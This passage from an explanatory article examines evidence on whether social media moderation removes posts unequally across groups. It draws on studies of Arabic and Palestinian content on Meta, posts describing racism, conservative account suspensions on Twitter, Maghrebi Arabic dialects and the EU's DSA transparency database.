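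The judges may have disagreed with Facebook partly over which groups the rules cover. The summary they read banned praise for groups engaged in terrorism but didn't name any. A judge who doesn't consider Hamas a terrorist group would find no violation in a post praising it, but Facebook would, because Hamas is on its list. In that case the moderators would have applied the rule as the company intended, and the dispute would be about the list. A similar dispute concerned the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr". In July 2024 Meta said it would stop banning posts for using the word unless they broke another rule.

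The 448 posts came from people who saw the request and chose to respond, so they are not a random sample, and only 4% of the responses were from Palestine. About two-thirds of the contributors had appealed, and only 16 of these roughly 300 appeals succeeded. That success rate of about 5% is far below the "nearly half" in the leaked documents, but people whose posts Facebook had restored would have had less reason to submit them as deleted posts.

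Human Rights Watch collected complaints on a larger scale for *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). It asked the public for examples of suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine and reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, all from October and November 2023. It judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. The cases are good evidence that Meta restricted many harmless posts, and they showed recurring patterns that Meta could investigate. The 1,049-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how differently Meta treated the two sides, because it also depends on who heard about the request and trusted the organization enough to reply.

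### Posts about experiencing racism

Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by starting with posts that are still up. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (2024), Cinoo Lee and colleagues took real posts from a neighbourhood social network and compared those in which people described being the target of racism with others. Five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models, flagged the posts describing racism disproportionately often, and human users did the same when asked which posts to remove.

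The study shows that replacing software with people, or people with software, would not necessarily solve the problem. Its results also fit what Black participants told Haimson and colleagues about the posts they had lost. The researchers found that rewording the guidelines made people less likely to flag these posts, whatever their politics. In a separate experiment, seeing such a post suppressed was enough to make Black Americans think worse of the community and of their own place in it.

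But a flagged post may not be removed. On a real platform, a moderator might review it and leave it up, or nobody might report it. The study also compares posts by subject rather than by author. It therefore shows how a platform could remove more of a group's posts without anyone knowing who belongs to the group, but it doesn't measure how many more are removed.

### Whether platforms suppress conservatives

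American conservatives have long accused platforms of political bias, and the conservatives in the survey by Haimson and colleagues reported more removals. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined one explanation in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). They followed 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half with a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half with one supporting Joe Biden. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended the Trump supporters' accounts 4.4 times as often.

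The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A rule that suspended people for sharing such links, whatever their politics, would therefore suspend more Trump supporters. Group B in the first table likewise has more removals even though the platform treats both groups alike.

The experts who rate news sites may lean left, and if they rate conservative sites unfairly, the rule is not neutral. To check for this, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from equal numbers of ordinary Democrats and Republicans, and then with ratings from Republicans alone. The Trump supporters still shared more links to low-quality sites. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, which together covered 16 countries.

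This is a strong reply to the objection about who rates quality. But ratings of whole sites don't show whether a particular story was false, and people may distrust a site only because they haven't heard of it. The study also didn't have Twitter's reasons for the suspensions. It shows that a large gap could arise without political bias, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias, though bias could have added to it.

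Haimson and colleagues review research on YouTube that reached a similar conclusion. Right-leaning videos had more comments removed, but they also attracted more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. A follow-up study found that moderation was equally likely on left- and right-leaning videos.

If differences in rule-breaking can explain why Twitter suspended more Trump supporters, they might also explain part of the gap between Arabic and Hebrew removals. BSR says that Palestinians are more likely to break the rule on dangerous organizations. The rules may still be unfair in both cases, as with a ban on reclaimed slurs.

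### Languages that companies serve poorly

Some differences between groups come from how well a platform handles their languages. The leaked documents show that Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech into Dari or Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, and that Afghans who wanted to report a post found the menus only in English. In India, the company left up much anti-Muslim material because it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali. Arabic speakers complained mainly of over-removal, so poor language skills can lead a platform to remove either too much or too little.

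*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, examines the moderation of posts in the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. More than 100 million people speak these dialects, but developers have little good text in them for training filters. People often write them in Latin letters and numerals, or mix them with French. The same word can mean a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

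Elswah interviewed six moderators, six current or former employees of platforms or their research teams, and two campaigners. The moderators said they received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever dialect they themselves spoke. One who worked on TikTok had to judge about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Companies also train filters on decisions made by people who don't speak the dialect, and the filters can repeat those people's mistakes. BSR suspected the same problem with Palestinian Arabic.

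In Elswah's online survey of 111 people from the three countries, about 41% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Whether that is high is hard to judge without a comparable survey of, say, French speakers. One Moroccan influencer said each Instagram story usually drew about 20,000 viewers, but barely 1,000 when it mentioned Palestine. Instagram may have hidden those stories, or followers may have skipped them. Only Instagram's records of which users it offered the stories to could show which happened.

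According to EFF, a 2025 report by the same center found that training data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, an East African language, also contained errors and bias. The report attributed this partly to the small number of annotators who speak these languages. These studies explain how mistakes arise, but they don't measure how many harmless posts platforms remove in each language.

### Meta's new rules and Europe's records

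On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. It would use software to search only for serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and would rely on users to report most others. That May, the company said its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment had become slightly more common.

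Meta didn't break these figures down by group. Black and transgender users may now lose fewer harmless posts, but they may also see more abuse. Relying on user reports could also bring back some over-removal if users are quick to flag posts about racism, as Cinoo Lee and colleagues found.

The European Union requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and has published the explanations in a database since September 2023. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the reason for it and whether the platform used automation. *The DSA's Transparency Database*, by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, analysed 353 million entries from eight large platforms, covering the database's first 100 days. It found that some entries didn't match the platforms' own transparency reports.

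Researchers can use the database to compare what share of removals each platform automates, but not to find out whose posts a platform wrongly removes, because it doesn't include the text of the posts or the groups their authors belong to, and platforms don't have to state what language a post is in. It also leaves out everything the platforms kept up, so it can't be used to measure under-removal.

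Another part of the same law could fill that gap. Since 29 October 2025, it has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms through national regulators. No published study seems to have used this route yet to compare removals between groups.

Language would be a practical place to start, because researchers can identify it from the post without knowing anything about the author. They could request random samples of removed and remaining posts in Arabic and German, for example, and have native speakers label them under the platform's rules. The two groups should be sampled separately because wrongful removals are rare among all posts. Weighting each sample by that group's share of all posts in the language would then give false positive and false negative rates for each language.
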